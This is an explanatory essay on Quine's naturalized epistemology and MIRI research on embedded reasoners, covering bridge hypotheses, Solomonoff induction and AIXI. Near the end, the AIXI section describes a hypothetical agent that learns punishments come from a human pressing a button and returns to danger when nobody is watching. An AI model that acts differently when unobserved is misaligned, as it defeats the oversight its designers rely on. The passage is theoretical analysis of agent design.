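# Quine's naturalized epistemology and the problem of embedded reasoners in MIRI's research

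## Quine's 1969 argument that the knower is part of nature

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people acquire it and what entitles them to their beliefs. Many of its best-known modern theories treat the knower as a mind that must decide what counts as good evidence before it may trust physics or biology. The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000) asked what changes when the knower is a physical thing inside the world it studies. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, later asked a similar question about artificial reasoners.

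*Epistemology Naturalized* (Quine 1969) is the main text. It proposes naturalized epistemology, which studies how evidence leads to theory as a question within natural science, with the knower as a physical subject. Much of the essay explains why an older project failed, and the proposal makes little sense without that history.

### Meaning and truth

Quine begins with the foundations of mathematics because work there divides into two kinds. Conceptual studies clarify meaning by defining some concepts in terms of others, ideally obscure ones in terms of clear ones, while doctrinal studies establish truth by proving some laws from others, ideally less obvious ones from obvious ones. Conceptual success would help the doctrinal work, because if mathematicians could define all their concepts in purely logical terms, every mathematical truth would become a truth of logic. Truths of logic are either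 obvious or follow from obvious ones by obvious steps. But mathematics reduces only to logic plus set theory, the theory of collections, and the axioms of set theory are less certain than most of the theorems that follow from them.

Knowledge of nature has the same two sides, and the hope is to base both on sense experience. The conceptual task is to explain in sensory terms what a body (an ordinary physical object) is, and the doctrinal task is to justify beliefs about nature in those terms.

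David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, tried both. On the conceptual side, he identified bodies with sense impressions. He thought common sense was confused in treating an apple as one lasting thing, distinct from the many brief impressions of it. Identifying the two gave some certainty, since a statement about the apple now in view becomes a statement about an impression, which the viewer knows directly. But general statements and statements about the future remained uncertain. "Grass is green" covers far more grass than anyone has looked at, and past impressions don't logically imply the next one. Quine saw no progress on this problem since Hume, and wrote that "The Humean predicament is the human predicament."

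### Why Carnap's construction gave no translation

The conceptual side did advance, with the help of two new tools. The first was contextual definition, which Quine credits to Jeremy Bentham. To explain a term this way, it is enough to show how to translate whole sentences that contain it. For example, we can understand a sentence about how many children the average family has without finding an object called "the average family." The second tool was set theory, which let philosophers build sets of impressions, sets of those sets, and so on, in the hope of finding structures that behave as bodies should.

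Bertrand Russell proposed to construct the external world from sense data using logic and set theory, and Rudolf Carnap came nearest to doing it, in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* ("The Logical Structure of the World", 1928). Carnap used the term rational reconstruction for his project of rebuilding talk about the physical world in these terms. Any construction would do if it made talk of physical things come out right, whether or not it matched how anyone had actually come to think about them.

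Carnap did not expect certainty from this translation, since a sentence in purely sensory vocabulary may still imply more than any set of observations can prove. But Quine saw good reasons to want it anyway. It would lay out the sensory evidence for science and show that physical concepts are in principle dispensable, and so at least as respectable as the concepts that replace them.

Verhaegh's *Quine's Argument from Despair* explains where the construction broke down. Carnap had to translate sentences of the form "quality *q* is at point *x, y, z* at time *t*", which means assigning the colours of a two-dimensional visual field to points in three-dimensional space. He listed conditions that the whole assignment should meet as far as possible, but he did not define "is at". This was because some colour experiences are hallucinations or disturbances of the eye, and a single experience can't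 be identified as one of these on its own. Someone who sees a red patch can judge whether a red thing is there only by how the patch fits with the rest of what they see, earlier and later. New experience can therefore always force a change in the assignment, and a rule that stays open to revision in this way cannot serve as a definition.

By 1936 Carnap had given up on full translation. He allowed "reduction forms", which state some of what a sentence implies and some of what implies it, without giving an equivalent. For example, a rule for "soluble" might be that if a thing is in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This leaves open whether sugar that never gets wet is soluble, so nobody can use the rule to eliminate the word. Quine thought this concession removed the last advantage of reconstruction over psychology. If the links between experience and science will fall short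 of translation anyway, he argued, it is better to find out how people actually develop science than "to fabricate a fictitious structure to a similar effect".

Quine also explained the failure through confirmation holism, the thesis that experience tests bodies of theory and not single statements. A typical statement about bodies, he wrote, "has no fund of experiential implications it can call its own". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Epistemology* illustrates the point with litmus paper. If the paper fails to change colour as predicted, the experimenter can give up the belief that the liquid is an acid, that the paper is litmus paper, or that they are not hallucinating. The failed prediction shows that something in the block of beliefs is false, but not which part. Sentence-by-sentence translation into sensory terms therefore fails, because the individual sentences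 have no separate sensory content. At best one could translate a whole theory at once, which "would translate the whole but none of the parts".

### The human subject as a natural phenomenon

Quine asks "Why not settle for psychology?" and proposes that epistemology continue as a chapter of psychology that studies a physical human subject. The subject receives a controlled input, such as patterns of light at various frequencies, and eventually produces a description of the three-dimensional world and its history. Quine wants to study the relation between the "meager" input and the "torrential" output for much the same reasons as traditional epistemologists, to see how evidence bears on theory and how far theory goes beyond it. Unlike them, he lets the investigator use everything science has found out about light, eyes and learning.

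Earlier philosophers ruled out using psychology in epistemology as circular, since psychology is one of the sciences that epistemology was supposed to validate. Quine accepts that the circle would ruin an attempt at validation. But he has given up on deducing science from observation, and someone who only wants to understand the link between the two can use any available information, including the results of the science under study. The resulting understanding will be no better than that science. Quine compares this situation to that of a sailor who has to rebuild his boat while staying afloat in it. He takes the image from Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers that also included Carnap.

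Quine argues that epistemology and natural science contain each other, a relation he calls reciprocal containment. The old epistemology hoped to contain natural science by constructing it from sense data. Now natural science contains epistemology. Yet the old containment survives in a way, because the psychologist who studies the subject is also a physical thing with sense organs. All of the psychologist's science, including the account of the subject, is a projection from stimulations like the ones the subject receives. Quine writes that investigators see that "our position in the world is just like his". This symmetry seems to make the essay more than a proposal to move epistemology into psychology, because the theory of the knower must also apply to the person who holds it.

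Treating the knower as part of the physical world also lets Quine settle what counts as observation. Light strikes the retina in two dimensions, yet people see a three-dimensional scene without conscious inference. Rational reconstruction had to start from the conscious scene, because a justification must begin with something the subject is aware of. Quine drops that requirement and says that A comes before B in the order of knowledge if A is causally nearer than B to the sensory receptors, whatever the subject is conscious of.

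Extending this to language is harder. Around 1932 the Vienna Circle argued over whether basic observation reports describe sense impressions, external things ("A red cube is standing on the table") or a relation between a perceiver and a thing ("Otto now sees a red cube on the table"). Quine first tries defining an observation sentence as one on which a speaker's verdict depends only on present stimulation. That is too strict, because understanding a sentence draws on stored information. Exempting that information would require a line between knowing what words mean and knowing facts, and Quine had long denied that there is one. So he instead defines an observation sentence as one on which all speakers of a language give the same verdict under the same stimulation. "That is an X-ray tube" can then be an observation sentence among physicists but not among the public, because a novice sees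 glass, metal and wires where a physicist sees an X-ray tube.

"The same stimulation" is the weak point here, because no two people have the same nerve endings. In *Quine's naturalism*, a 2025 defence of Quine, Chen notes that Quine's 2000 paper located what speakers share in the object they are both responding to, rather than at their nerve endings.

Quine leaves a place for invented models of the knower. He says that something like the old reconstruction may still be useful, because imaginative constructions can hint at actual psychological processes, "in much the way that mechanical simulations can". He does not develop the remark.

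### Is the failure of one project enough?

An obvious objection is that Quine concludes too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* reports the charge that his argument is a non sequitur, since by 1969 most epistemologists had stopped looking for certainty and could agree that Carnap's project had failed while still asking what justifies a belief. This objection seems right to many readers as a response to the argument in the 1969 essay, and it is hard to see how the failure of one ambitious programme could rule out every modest one.

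Verhaegh answers that Quine had a stronger argument, which he used both before and after the essay. Reports of pure sense experience were supposed to be a starting point independent of science. Quine denied that they were, holding that "sense data are posits too". George Berkeley, for instance, set out to derive depth from two-dimensional visual data. According to Quine, he did so because he knew that the surface of the eye is two-dimensional, which is a fact about anatomy that introspection does not reveal. If the starting point already depends on science, asking for less than certainty does not help the modest epistemologist, because even a less certain foundation would need a starting point outside science, and none exists.

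### Can psychology say what anyone ought to believe?

Kim (1988) makes the best-known objection in *What is "Naturalized Epistemology"?*. On the traditional account, knowledge requires belief, truth and justification, and Kim calls justification "the only specifically epistemic component" of the three. Justification is normative, since calling a belief justified means that it is, in some sense, a good one to hold. Psychology describes how inputs cause beliefs, and it can do this equally well for a careful physicist and a wishful thinker. Kim therefore argues that if Quine replaces the study of justification with a causal science of cognition, he gives up the study of knowledge too, and what remains is no longer epistemology.

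Quine had already rejected this kind of charge in 1986, two years before Kim's paper, when he replied to the philosopher Morton White that naturalizing epistemology does not discard norms. He called normative epistemology "a branch of engineering", the "technology of truth-seeking" or, more cautiously, of prediction. It uses statistics to expose the gambler's fallacy, psychology to expose illusions and wishful thinking, and physics and neurology to discount reports of the occult. Once the goal of inquiry is fixed as truth or prediction, what one ought to do becomes a factual question about what works, just as an engineer who knows what a bridge is for can work out what makes a good one.

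In *Epistemology as Engineering?*, Wrenn (2006) separates seven versions of the objection and finds that the reply answers four of them.

| Version | What naturalized epistemology supposedly cannot do | Does the engineering reply suffice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | Have any normative consequences | Yes |
| Evaluative | Rate ways of forming beliefs as better or worse | Yes |
| Prescriptive | Tell people how to form beliefs | Yes |
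| Hypothetical | Give norms relative to a goal | Yes |
| Categorical | Give norms that hold whatever one's goals, or say what has value in itself | No |
| External well-motivated | Give norms relative to goals worth having | No, though it helps |
| Internal well-motivated | Show, from within epistemology, that its goals are worth having | No |

Wrenn's example for the first four is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. Neuroscientists used it to infer where the brain processes information, although neurons do this with electrical signals. In 2001 a team measured blood flow and electrical activity at the same time. Blood flow matched the input to a brain area and the processing inside it, but not the signals the area sent out. Because of this ordinary empirical result, neuroscientists should use fMRI to find areas that receive or process signals,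 but should not rely on it to find areas that send them.

The other three versions concern why anyone should care about the goal. An engineer can work out which bridge will carry the traffic but not, from engineering alone, whether crossing the river is worthwhile in itself. Wrenn points out that Quine also seems to claim that epistemology needs only norms relative to a goal, and that his only apparent reason is that his theory supplies no others. This criticism is fair, but Quine still has a better reply to Kim than one might expect, because Kim's objection, at least on a first reading, is the simple version.

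Most later interpreters agree with Quine that his epistemology keeps some norms. Johnsen (2005), in *How to Read "Epistemology Naturalized"*, blames the confusion on Quine's wording. Quine writes of surrendering "the epistemological burden" to psychology, but he proposes to give up only rational reconstruction. On Johnsen's reading, psychology identifies the norms people follow when they build theories. People should follow these norms, subject to revision, because nobody can judge them from outside all theory. Carlson, in *Traditional Epistemology and Epistemology Naturalized*, finds that Quine still aims to improve beliefs, in large part by clarifying concepts. Chen lists norms that Quine endorsed, including testing hypotheses by prediction and preferring simple hypotheses that disturb existing beliefs as little as possible.

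None of this explains why truth or prediction should be the goal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the dispute roughly there. It discusses one attempt at an answer, by the naturalist Hilary Kornblith, who argues that people need reliable ways of finding out how to get whatever they want, so anyone with goals has a reason to care about reliable belief. The argument applies to nearly everyone, but it depends on people having goals, and philosophers who think that epistemic norms bind regardless of goals will not accept it.

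### Stroud's sceptic

Barry Stroud had a different worry, about Quine's separation of what the world supplies to the subject from what the subject adds. Stroud argued that if the input is as meager as Quine says, the world could be quite different from the subject's description of it, and the subject could never show that it wasn't. He thought the psychologist studying the subject had the same problem. Stroud borrowed Neurath's image of a ship and imagined sawing around the small part that represents sensory data and setting the rest adrift.

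As Verhaegh presents it, Quine answers that the sceptic also reasons from within science. People learned to distrust their eyes by discovering illusions, and a mirage counts as an illusion only in contrast to real bodies. They learned from science how little the senses deliver. The distinction between input and theory is therefore part of the theory, and nobody can use it to question the whole theory from a position of "cosmic exile". Doubts about parts of science, even large ones, remain intelligible, and scientists deal with them as they deal with other doubts.

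Critics reply that a sceptic does not need actual illusions, since the mere possibility of error, or a request for adequate reasons, is enough. Quine did not claim to have refuted the sceptic, and his use of Darwin shows his limited aim. He found some encouragement about human habits of induction in the fact that creatures whose expectations are consistently wrong tend to die before they reproduce. But biology itself depends on induction, so he did not offer this as a justification. He took for granted that induction works, and observed that Darwinian biology, if true, helps explain why.

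## Bridge hypotheses: linking a reasoner's data to the physical world, 2011–2013

The best-documented link between Quine and the people around MIRI is a March 2011 post on LessWrong, a group blog about rationality and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, wrote much of the blog's early content. In the post, *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, Luke Muehlhauser (2011), who blogged about philosophy, told LessWrong's readers that philosophers already had a name for their views, "Quinean naturalism". He listed what those views shared with Quine's. Both treat philosophy as continuous with science, reject knowledge that is independent of experience, and hold that studying knowledge means studying how brains work. They also answer the charge of circularity in the same way. Yudkowsky had written that people can judge how far to trust their minds only by using the minds they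 currently have, which is close to what Quine meant by the boat that sailors rebuild at sea.

### Resemblance or influence?

Yudkowsky rejected the suggestion of a debt in a comment under the post. He wrote that he had invented "the relevant positions" himself when his work on AI needed them, and had then searched for the nearest match in philosophy so that he could talk to philosophers in their terms. He thought some ideas take less work to reinvent than to look up and modify. Muehlhauser accepted this account, and his follow-up post, *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (2011), repeats that Yudkowsky made most of his philosophical progress alone and looked for similar positions afterwards.

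Yudkowsky also objected that shared premises don't count for much. Muehlhauser had pointed out that both camps deny libertarian free will, the idea that choices escape ordinary causes. Yudkowsky thought denying it was too easy to be interesting. He wanted to know which algorithms in the brain produce the feeling of free choice, and thus the philosophical debate about it. He did not think Quine's followers were doing that work. Muehlhauser replied that some were, citing Eric Schwitzgebel's research on how introspection leads philosophers into confusion. He added that philosophers can do useful things besides tracing confusions to algorithms, as Yudkowsky himself had done.

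Muehlhauser put naturalized epistemology at the top of a list of useful ideas from philosophy. Yudkowsky replied that saying epistemology belongs to cognitive science does not tell anyone how to build an AI. "At best it introduces a move on the gameboard," he wrote, and Muehlhauser agreed.

This exchange is good evidence that LessWrong's philosophy resembles Quine's, but weak evidence that Quine influenced it. Muehlhauser is inconsistent about influence, since he traces LessWrong's philosophy to "roots in Quinean naturalism" and later in the same post remarks on how much LessWrong got right without much contact with that tradition. But Yudkowsky's denial is also narrow. The positions he said he had invented were about ethics, and Muehlhauser extended the claim to "most of this stuff".

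Other commenters argued that Quine's influence was indirect. One observed that philosophers like Quine were rare before him and common after him, and that people rarely remember where they picked up an idea. Another replied that he had reached many of the same conclusions as a boy, from science fiction and popular science, years before he heard of Quine. That doesn't rule out indirect influence, because Quine's ideas could have reached popular writers too. Plausible carriers include the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was Quine's student, and Gary Drescher, an AI researcher who drew on Dennett and whose work Yudkowsky admired. Nobody in the discussion showed that any particular idea had spread this way.

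A professional philosopher who commented under the name djc thought Muehlhauser was wrong to choose Quine as LessWrong's philosophical predecessor. LessWrong's philosophy, djc wrote, was "logical empiricism with a computational twist". On this view, LessWrong was closer to the logical empiricism of Carnap and the Vienna Circle, whose project Quine had declared a failure. Muehlhauser partly accepted this, and said many AI programs could be seen as a computational update to Carnap's *Aufbau*.

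One commenter thought Quine's epistemology was simply wrong. In this commenter's view, LessWrong works out how a perfectly rational being would learn, then how humans learn, and uses the comparison to improve humans, while Quine stops at how humans learn. The boat metaphor also seemed confused to the commenter, who wanted to replace it with Bayesian epistemology, in which a reasoner starts with a prior (a probability for each hypothesis) and uses a fixed mathematical rule to update those probabilities on evidence, with no need to tear up planks.

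Quine treated norms as a kind of engineering, so the complaint that he only describes is mistaken. There is still a disagreement, because the ideal reasoner is supposed to set a standard for everyone's learning, and Quine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* notes, allowed no standpoint outside science from which to set one. It is also unclear whether Bayesian updating replaces Neurath's boat, Quine's image for revising our theories while relying on them. Updating turns a prior into new probabilities, but it doesn't determine which prior to start with or what to do when every hypothesis on the list is wrong.

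Updating also requires the probability of an observation given a hypothesis. This is easy to calculate when the hypothesis is about a coin and the observation is "heads", but much harder when the hypothesis describes atoms and the observation is a patch of red in the reasoner's visual field, because nothing in a list of atoms is labelled "what I see". MIRI's work on embedded reasoners began with this problem.

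### A tile that sees colours

*Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020) collects posts on how to design a reasoner that treats itself, its data and its conclusions as parts of the physical world. Yudkowsky had set out his thoughts on Facebook and answered questions there for several hours. Bensinger turned this material into posts, and Yudkowsky and others commented on the drafts. The aim was to publish open problems in "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that is safe and beneficial, while using as little of Yudkowsky's time as possible. The first post, *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), which does not mention Quine, traces the problem to algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the programs that produce it, and to formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief.

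The post's main example is an imaginary agent called Cai, whose data are a sequence of colours that arrive in groups of four. The groups so far are CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta. Cai has to predict the next group.

Cai starts with some assumptions. It takes the world to be a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles that change in steps according to fixed local rules. The grid is three tiles by three, and each tile is white, gray or black. Cai takes itself to be the black tile in the centre. Since tiles don't affect each other diagonally, Cai can sense only its four immediate neighbours, and it guesses that the four colours stand for the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. (Bensinger notes that talk of what Cai "believes" means only that it weighs predictions and picks actions as if it had the belief.)

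Here is one explanation of the data, which Bensinger calls Hypothesis A. Black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and gray tiles look magenta. The laws of this world are rather fussy:

- Adjacent gray and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile with a white tile on one side and a gray one on the opposite side turns black.
- A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile, in which case it stays black.

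In Hypothesis B, the only law is that adjacent gray and white tiles swap shades. A gray tile that touches two white ones turns both of them gray. The complication is in Cai's senses instead. Colours match shades as in Hypothesis A, except that a gray tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black.

The table shows both hypotheses step by step. Each grid is written row by row from top to bottom, with W for white, G for gray and B for black. Cai is the B in the middle.

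| Step | Colours seen | World under Hypothesis A | World under Hypothesis B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | CYYM | WWW / WBG / BBB | WWW / WBG / BBB |
| 2 | CYYY | WWG / WBW / BBB | WWG / WBW / BBB |
| 3 | CYCM | WBW / WBG / BBB | WGW / WBG / BBB |
| 4 | CYYY | WWG / WBW / BBB | GWG / WBW / BBB |
| 5 | Not yet seen | WBW / WBG / BBB, so Cai should see CYCM | WGW / GBG / BBB, so Cai should see CMCM |

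Both hypotheses fit all four observations. They first differ about the world at step 3, where the northern tile is black under A and gray under B, but Cai sees cyan either way. By step 4 they also differ about the upper-left corner, which Cai can't see. The difference first affects what Cai sees at step 5, because under B the gray in that corner spreads to the western tile.

The rule that matches colours to shades is a bridge rule. When a reasoner treats such a rule as uncertain and revises it in the light of evidence, Bensinger calls it a bridge hypothesis. Hypothesis A has the simpler bridge and B has the simpler physics. In terms of Bayes' rule, if *W* is a hypothesis about the world, *b* is a bridge and *D* is the data, then

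P(*W*, *b* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *W*, *b*) × P(*W*, *b*).

The probability of the data depends on *W* and *b* together, and *W* alone implies nothing about colours. This resembles Quine's confirmation holism, since a failed prediction may count against the physics or against the bridge. After four steps both of Cai's hypotheses give the data a probability of 1, so which one Cai should prefer depends entirely on the prior.

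Carnap's assignment of colours to points in space was not a definition, because it was open to revision. A bridge hypothesis is not meant to be a definition, so it can be revised for the same reasons as any other belief.

### How much freedom a bridge should have

Letting bridges vary creates a new problem, because a sufficiently complicated bridge can make any physical theory fit any data. Bensinger imagines a reasoner that concludes the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of its atoms to some complex experience. The physics is very simple, but the bridge contains all the complexity. Hypothesis B also simplifies the physics by complicating the bridge, though to a lesser degree, since one exception in Cai's senses removes most of the complications from the laws of its world.

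Requiring very simple bridges has the opposite effect. The simplest bridge equates what exists with what the reasoner experiences, so a reasoner that adopts it will conclude that the world consists of objects structured just like its own mental states. Hume reached roughly this view when he identified an apple with impressions of it.

So a reasoner has to count complexity in both places, and Bensinger does not give a formula for weighing one against the other. He accepts that Cai may be unable to rule out either hypothesis without more data. This seems fine for Cai, since the next observation could rule one out. It is more worrying when two hypotheses agree on every future observation and differ only about tiles that never affect what the reasoner sees, because the reasoner can then choose between them only by its prior.

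Bensinger objects to avoiding the problem by giving an AI fixed bridge axioms, which are rules it can never doubt about how its data relate to the world. Programmers are not completely certain of current physics, or of any account of how an AI's perceptual states arise from it, and preventing the AI from doubting the rules would not make them true. The danger is greatest when the AI's hardware is likely to change. Suppose someone replaces a robot's camera with one that swaps red and green. A robot that can revise its bridge hypothesis can work out that its camera is different, but one with a bridge axiom has to conclude that grass has turned red.

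### Bridges to the reasoner's own hardware

So far the bridges have linked Cai's colours to the tiles next to it, but those colours are also physical events somewhere inside Cai, and its model of the world can't account for them. A single black tile can't do the computations needed to compare hypotheses about cellular automata, so either those computations happen outside the grid, as if Cai were plugged into a simulation, or the world is far more complicated than Cai thinks. To predict its own behaviour and its effects on its surroundings, Cai also needs bridges from its experience to whatever hardware produces that experience.

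People had to learn about their own brains from the outside. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood. Anatomists later examined other people's brain tissue under microscopes, found a fine mesh of connected cells, and inferred that the same kind of organ was doing their own thinking. An AI might have an easier time. If it could break its visual field down into ones and zeros and then examine its own transistors under a microscope, it would find high and low voltages, and would mainly have to guess which voltage corresponds to an introspected 1. Bensinger thinks some such guess always remains, because the AI's data and its physical theory are in different formats, which a programmer would call a type error, and something has to connect them.

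Bridges can also cover other kinds of information. A reasoner's data might include how much memory it is using, which is evidence that the universe contains a machine with at least that much memory. A bridge can link a decision to the movement that follows it, or equate an experience with a physical state, with neither causing the other. Bensinger's reasoner can therefore treat its inner states as evidence. Quine's 1969 account, which tied observation to the sensory receptors, barely covered such evidence.

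### Can a reasoner represent itself completely?

In a footnote, Bensinger wrote that no agent can explicitly represent the whole of itself, because it would have to represent itself representing itself, and so on without end. One reader called this "obviously false" and pointed to quining, a technique for writing programs that contain or print a full description of their own code. Such programs are finite, so self-reference alone does not produce an endless regress. Quining is named after Quine but is unrelated to *Epistemology Naturalized*.

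Another commenter replied that source code is only part of a running machine. It leaves out the contents of memory, the processor's registers and the voltages in the circuits. If a neural network misclassifies an image, the code that defines how its artificial neurons work and learn usually won't explain the mistake, so an engineer has to examine the trained network. A program could take a snapshot of its own memory, but the snapshot would be out of date by the time the program examined it.

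The first reader's side replied that every description stops at some level of detail, so if leaving out voltages makes a self-description incomplete, leaving out quarks does too. Others pointed out that programs can often look up their own variables while they run. Bensinger answered that an agent may be able to check any small part of itself at any time, but it can't contain a perfect map of its whole physical state at one moment. It could build and study an exact replica of itself, but the replica would be something like a cheat sheet, outside the agent.

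Yudkowsky allowed that an agent might, in some sense of "represent", be able to represent everything about itself, including the representation. He thought an agent with limited resources shouldn't bother, and that in any case it would not represent its own quarks.

Bensinger's conclusion is sounder than the argument in his footnote. A stronger argument for it is that part of a machine can be in fewer states than the whole machine, so the part can't have a distinct state for each state of the whole. A reasoner inside the world must therefore work with a compressed and partly mistaken picture of itself, and its bridge hypotheses about its own hardware must allow for that.

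Some readers thought a reasoner with a full copy of its own code might not need explicit bridges. A commenter called cousin_it described how this would work in updateless decision theory, a theory of choice that Wei Dai had proposed on LessWrong, and Dai endorsed the description. The agent knows its own source code and considers programs that describe whole worlds. It tries to prove statements of the form "if my code responds to inputs in this way, the world program behaves in that way". If a proof succeeds because some transistors in the simulated world compute the same function as the agent's code, the agent has in effect found itself there without a separate rule for matching data to physics. Yudkowsky suspected that the approach still assumed a clean boundary around the agent, with fixed inputs and outputs. Cousin_it disagreed, but acknowledged that the agent's goals have to refer to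 the world program itself, and that attempts to define a version with goals about its own perceptions had not succeeded.

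## Why the standard theory of induction leaves the reasoner out, 2014–2016

Bensinger's Cai had to choose between two hypotheses about its world and its senses. A general theory of learning has to specify which hypotheses a reasoner starts with and how much weight each gets. The best-known answer is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction published by the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff in 1964. No computer can carry it out, because it weighs every program that could have produced the data. MIRI's researchers admired the theory but objected that it leaves the predictor out of the world it predicts, a second fault that unlimited computing power would not fix.

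### Predicting with every program

Suppose a reasoner receives one bit per turn, a 0 or a 1, and has to predict the next. Solomonoff induction treats every program that prints bits as a hypothesis about the source of the data. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a MIRI technical report, describes the procedure:

1. Give each program *M* a starting weight of 2^(−⟨*M*⟩), where ⟨*M*⟩ is its length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
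2. After each observation, discard every program that printed a different bit or stopped printing.
3. Predict a 1 with a probability equal to the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

In a toy example with invented lengths, a 3-bit program prints only 0s, a 5-bit program prints 010101 and so on, and an 8-bit program prints 0101 followed by 1s forever. The data 0101 rule out the first program. The other two have weights of 1/32 and 1/256, so the reasoner assigns probability 8/9 to the next bit being 0.

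Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, connect Solomonoff induction to two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Ockham advised preferring the simplest. Solomonoff induction keeps every theory that fits but gives simpler ones more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter think it can be argued that "the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference is solved".

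Their confidence comes largely from a theorem that Solomonoff proved in 1978. If any computable probability distribution generates the data, the inductor's predictions converge to the true probabilities. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives the stronger form of the result, which limits the total error by the complexity of the true distribution. If μ is the true probability of the next bit, ξ is the inductor's, and *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the true distribution, then

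Σₜ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ *K*(μ) · ln 2.

The sum covers infinitely many turns but is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

The case where the source is a single 10-bit program shows why something like this holds. That program starts with a weight of 1/1,024, and the inductor never discards it. Each time the inductor gives the actual next bit a probability below one half, it discards more than half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 1/1,024, so this can happen at most ten times.

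### AIXI

Marcus Hutter extended the theory from prediction to action in 2000. His ideal agent, AIXI, takes an action each turn and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action on turn *k* in one line:

aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_oₖrₖ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘrₘ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each *q* is a program for a whole environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length. The last sum applies Solomonoff's weighting again, to the programs for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, meaning that a universal computer U, running *q* on AIXI's actions, would return exactly those observations and rewards. The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present turn to the last turn, *m*. With the alternating sums and maxima, AIXI looks ahead like a chess player, averaging over the environment's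 possible responses and picking the best action at each of its own moves.

Hutter calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, in quotation marks because nobody can run it. A scaled-down approximation had learned to play Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. AIXI is still a standard reference point, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it as the upper bound on intelligence, since no agent can expect more reward on average across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. Soares accepts that if real agents faced the problem AIXI solves, building general intelligence would just be a matter of approximating it, but he denies that they face that problem.

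### The Cartesian boundary

Yudkowsky explained why in January 2016, in two short entries on Arbital, a website for teaching technical subjects. *Cartesian agent* describes an agent that is a separate system from its environment. The name comes from René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are different substances. The agent and environment are usually formalized as two distinct machines, with sensory information passing to the agent and motor commands passing to the environment. According to *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, nothing else can pass between them, so nothing that happens in such a universe can kill the agent or change how it thinks.

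Human beings are not like this. Eating a psychedelic mushroom changes how a person interprets sensory data, as well as the data itself. If someone drops an anvil on their own head, it destroys the brain that was making the observations, so no further observations follow.

AIXI's formula contains the boundary in two places. The environment program *q* receives AIXI's actions as input from outside and has no access to anything else about AIXI. The later maxima amount to a prediction that AIXI will keep choosing the best action by the same formula, whatever happens to its hardware, and no evidence can revise that prediction. Hutter himself now calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), which repeats a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but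 does not think the game is running their mind.

### Can AIXI expect to die?

Bensinger argued that an AIXI robot might drop an anvil on its head to see what happens, because none of its hypotheses include its own destruction. Yudkowsky called this the anvil problem. In Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI*, a fictional defender of AIXI named Xia proposes one fix after another.

Xia first suggests a scanner that reads AIXI's own transistors and feeds the results into its observations. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's output but would still assume that damage to those transistors can't corrupt its reasoning. Xia then suggests punishing AIXI a little more with each step towards a cliff. Bensinger expects AIXI to learn what its programmers consider dangerous rather than what is dangerous. He also expects that AIXI, as a good Bayesian, would learn that the punishments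 come from a human pressing a button, and would go back to the cliff when nobody was there to press it.

Xia's last idea is to add programs that halt, or that print a special symbol for death. Bensinger answers that a program that prints all the data so far and then "death" is always longer than some program that prints the same data and then more of the same. He argues that even a morning of bizarre toaster accidents would hardly suggest that the next attempt to make toast will end the universe, and that AIXI's own death is a similarly far-fetched hypothesis to AIXI.

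This last argument seems too quick, because AIXI can represent its own death. A commenter under *The Problem with AIXI* pointed out that standard AIXI already considers histories that end, since some programs run forever without printing anything more. Because of such programs, AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die.

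However, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death falls as it survives, even if the real risk stays the same. Suppose the true environment has a 10% chance of killing AIXI each turn, and compare it with an otherwise identical hypothesis that carries no risk. Each turn AIXI survives favours the safe hypothesis. After 20 turns, the odds on the risky one have fallen to about 12% of their starting value (0.9²⁰), and only AIXI's death could have raised them. Martin and colleagues prove that the estimated risk on AIXI's actual path goes to zero however dangerous the world is. AIXI can still believe that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal.

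They also found that whether an agent seeks or avoids death can depend on the range of rewards its designers choose, because death counts as a reward of zero forever. An agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if rewards run from 0 to 1, and seek it if all rewards are negative.

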